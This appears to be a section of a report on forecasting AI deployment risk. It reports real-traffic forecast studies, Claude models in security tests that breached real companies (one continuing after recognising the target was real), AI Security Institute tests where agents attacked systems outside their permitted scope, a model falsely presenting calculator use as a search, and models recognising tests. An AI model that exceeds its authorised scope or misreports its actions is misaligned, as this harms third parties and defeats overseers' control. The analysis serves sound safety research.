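Williams and colleagues at OpenAI provide better evidence about changing use because they compared forecasts with real traffic. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then measured how often the replies showed each kind of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its forecasts before looking at the actual rates. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

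For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. Its advantage was clearer among the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate in 8.

The researchers also separated two causes of error, much as Hausfather and colleagues did for climate models. They had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment, which removed the error caused by an outdated mix of conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

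The worst forecast was for how often an AI model would use a web browser as a calculator while falsely presenting this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

These results suggest that a forecast can remain useful when people gradually change how they use a chatbot. They are much weaker evidence about agents, because the comparison excluded business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent and programs that call the model directly. Williams and colleagues describe their forecasts as "conditional on the sampled traffic distribution" and do not claim that they would remain accurate if a model's capabilities changed suddenly.

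Their method can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in direct testing in general. Jones and colleagues can forecast rarer failures, but only for a fixed mix of queries. None of these studies tests a forecast of very rare failures after the mix has changed.

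### Tests that reached real organisations

Safety tests also assume certain conditions, and in 2026 some of those assumptions proved false. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Kumari reports in *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* that a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

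*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) describes three outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the database of a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was probably real. Harmful software from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

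Anthropic found these incidents in 6 of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Two test conditions make this rate higher than it would be in normal use. The models had instructions to attack, and Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately left out safeguards to measure what the models could do. However, the review covered every run in which Claude might have reached the internet. If few of them actually had a connection, the rate among those that did was much higher.

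Anthropic called the incidents an "operational failure" because the models had received false information and did not try to escape. This is a reasonable account of the cause, but it offers limited reassurance about normal deployment, where agents often have internet access. A customer who misdescribes their company's network when asking an agent to test it could create a similar situation. Normal safeguards might stop the agent, but these tests did not measure how often they would.

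Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. Forecasters who estimate risk from victims' reports will therefore tend to undercount incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in a test that began on 25 July. According to OpenAI, AISI had intentionally given the agents internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests and actions. The instructions listed which systems the agents could attack. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond those limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

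This test is closer to normal deployment in one respect, because the internet connection was intentional and only instructions set the agent's limits. It is evidence that instructions alone are a weak safeguard for an agent given an attack task, but it does not measure how often agents with ordinary tasks and working filters would fail.

### Results with the safeguards switched off

In September AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra from a fully simulated environment, with the cyber classifiers again switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally after AISI clarified the limits in its instructions.

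To turn 29.2 per cent into a deployment risk, a forecaster also needs to know how often ordinary sessions put the model in a comparable situation and what share of its attempted attacks safeguards stop. AISI's test does not provide either number. If one in 100,000 sessions put the model in such a situation and safeguards stopped 99 per cent of the attacks it attempted, the model would complete about 3 attacks in 100 million sessions. If safeguards stopped only 90 per cent, it would complete about 29.

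The comparison between models is more useful because AISI tested them under similar conditions. If nothing else changed, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra would make completed attacks 4.6 times as common. Safeguards that had stopped 90 per cent of attacks would have to stop about 98 per cent to cancel the increase. OpenAI says it significantly strengthened its protections for Astra, but AISI's result cannot show whether that was enough.

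According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. This could bias the result either way, since a model might attack more freely in a setting it identifies as simulated or behave better in one it identifies as monitored. The problem is widespread. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations.

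Good results also depend on the conditions in which they were obtained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its hardest simulated attack on a company network in every uninterrupted run. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had given both models more internal access than AISI intended. They also ran without their usual safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. The result also did not show that the models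 could evade a capable security team.

The result is still strong evidence of greater capability, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. It also shows that the risk in normal deployment now depends heavily on safeguards and on an attacker's ability to get into the network.

Safeguards also change. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 statement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. A forecast based on the older safeguards could therefore have overestimated misuse of the newer model. But protection varied between companies, and AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

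### When the provider loses control of the model

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. OpenAI says it protects against misuse in layers, using trained refusals, automatic filters, and later detection and disruption of abuse. The filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, so they do not cover copies run elsewhere. Users can also weaken the trained refusals by training their copy further. The developer cannot recall the copies if the risk proves higher than expected.

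One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective for open-weight protein models, but that further training could undo its effect in some cases.

The change in risk can be much larger than the share of queries that move, because the people whom safeguards stop have the most to gain from switching. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 100 million queries are serious attempts at misuse, all of which would succeed without safeguards, and that safeguards stop all but 10 of them. If the people behind half of these attempts switch to an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards, all 500 of their attempts succeed, as do 5 of the 500 that remain. Successful misuse rises about 50-fold, from 10 attempts to 505, although only 500 of the 100 million queries have moved.

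This example overstates the usual harm of the switch, because it assumes that the provider's safeguards would otherwise work and that the open-weight model is as capable as the closed one. Skilled attackers can sometimes get round safeguards, and open-weight models have usually been less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

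The AI Futures Project cites a 7-month lag for Chinese models, which is at the top of AISI's newer range. The two estimates need not agree, because the 7-month figure is for general capability.

A forecaster can use the lag to estimate when safeguards might change. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If open-weight models still trail by 4 to 7 months, one with similar cyber capability would appear between January and April 2027. With the older lag, it would appear between March and July. These dates assume that a developer releases such a model and that Astra is no harder to match than earlier models were. They apply only to capability, since an equally capable model might be more or less likely to exceed its instructions.

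Defenders have limited time to prepare before the weights of a comparable model become public. A risk estimate that assumes a provider's safeguards are in place should therefore have an end date, or at least separate figures for before and after that release.

### Which conditions to state and when to revise

A useful risk forecast states its conditions precisely enough for someone to notice when they fail.

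| Condition to state | Observation that should prompt a revision |
|---|---|
| Users, purposes and number of queries | A use that was rare in the test becomes common, or use grows faster than assumed |
| Tools and access | The provider adds a tool, or a supposedly closed test turns out to have been open |
| Safeguards in force | The provider changes a filter, or testers find a quicker way round it |
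| Computing budget for each task | Users run the model for much longer than the test allowed |
| Control of the weights | Comparable weights become public, or someone steals the model |
| Capability of the model | A new model passes a test that the forecaster expected it to fail |

The computing budget belongs in the table because AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. New capability results can also make older risk estimates obsolete. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest network simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. After two models did, the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

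Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect most of the other changes. In the invented example at the start of this section, the original forecast implies 10 failures in the first 10 million queries, while the new mix produces about 20. A count of 20 or more would occur only about 0.3 per cent of the time under the old mix, so it would be good evidence of a change. But getting an accurate count would require someone to find every failure among the 10 million queries.

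Checking the mix of queries takes far less data. If the riskier setting was absent from the test, a random sample of 10,000 recent queries would contain about 100 from that setting, probably with no failures among them. The developer could then test that setting separately and update the forecast before many failures had occurred. For an open-weight model, nobody has a complete record of queries to sample from, so forecasters must rely more on surveys of use and on incident reports, which miss attacks that victims never notice.
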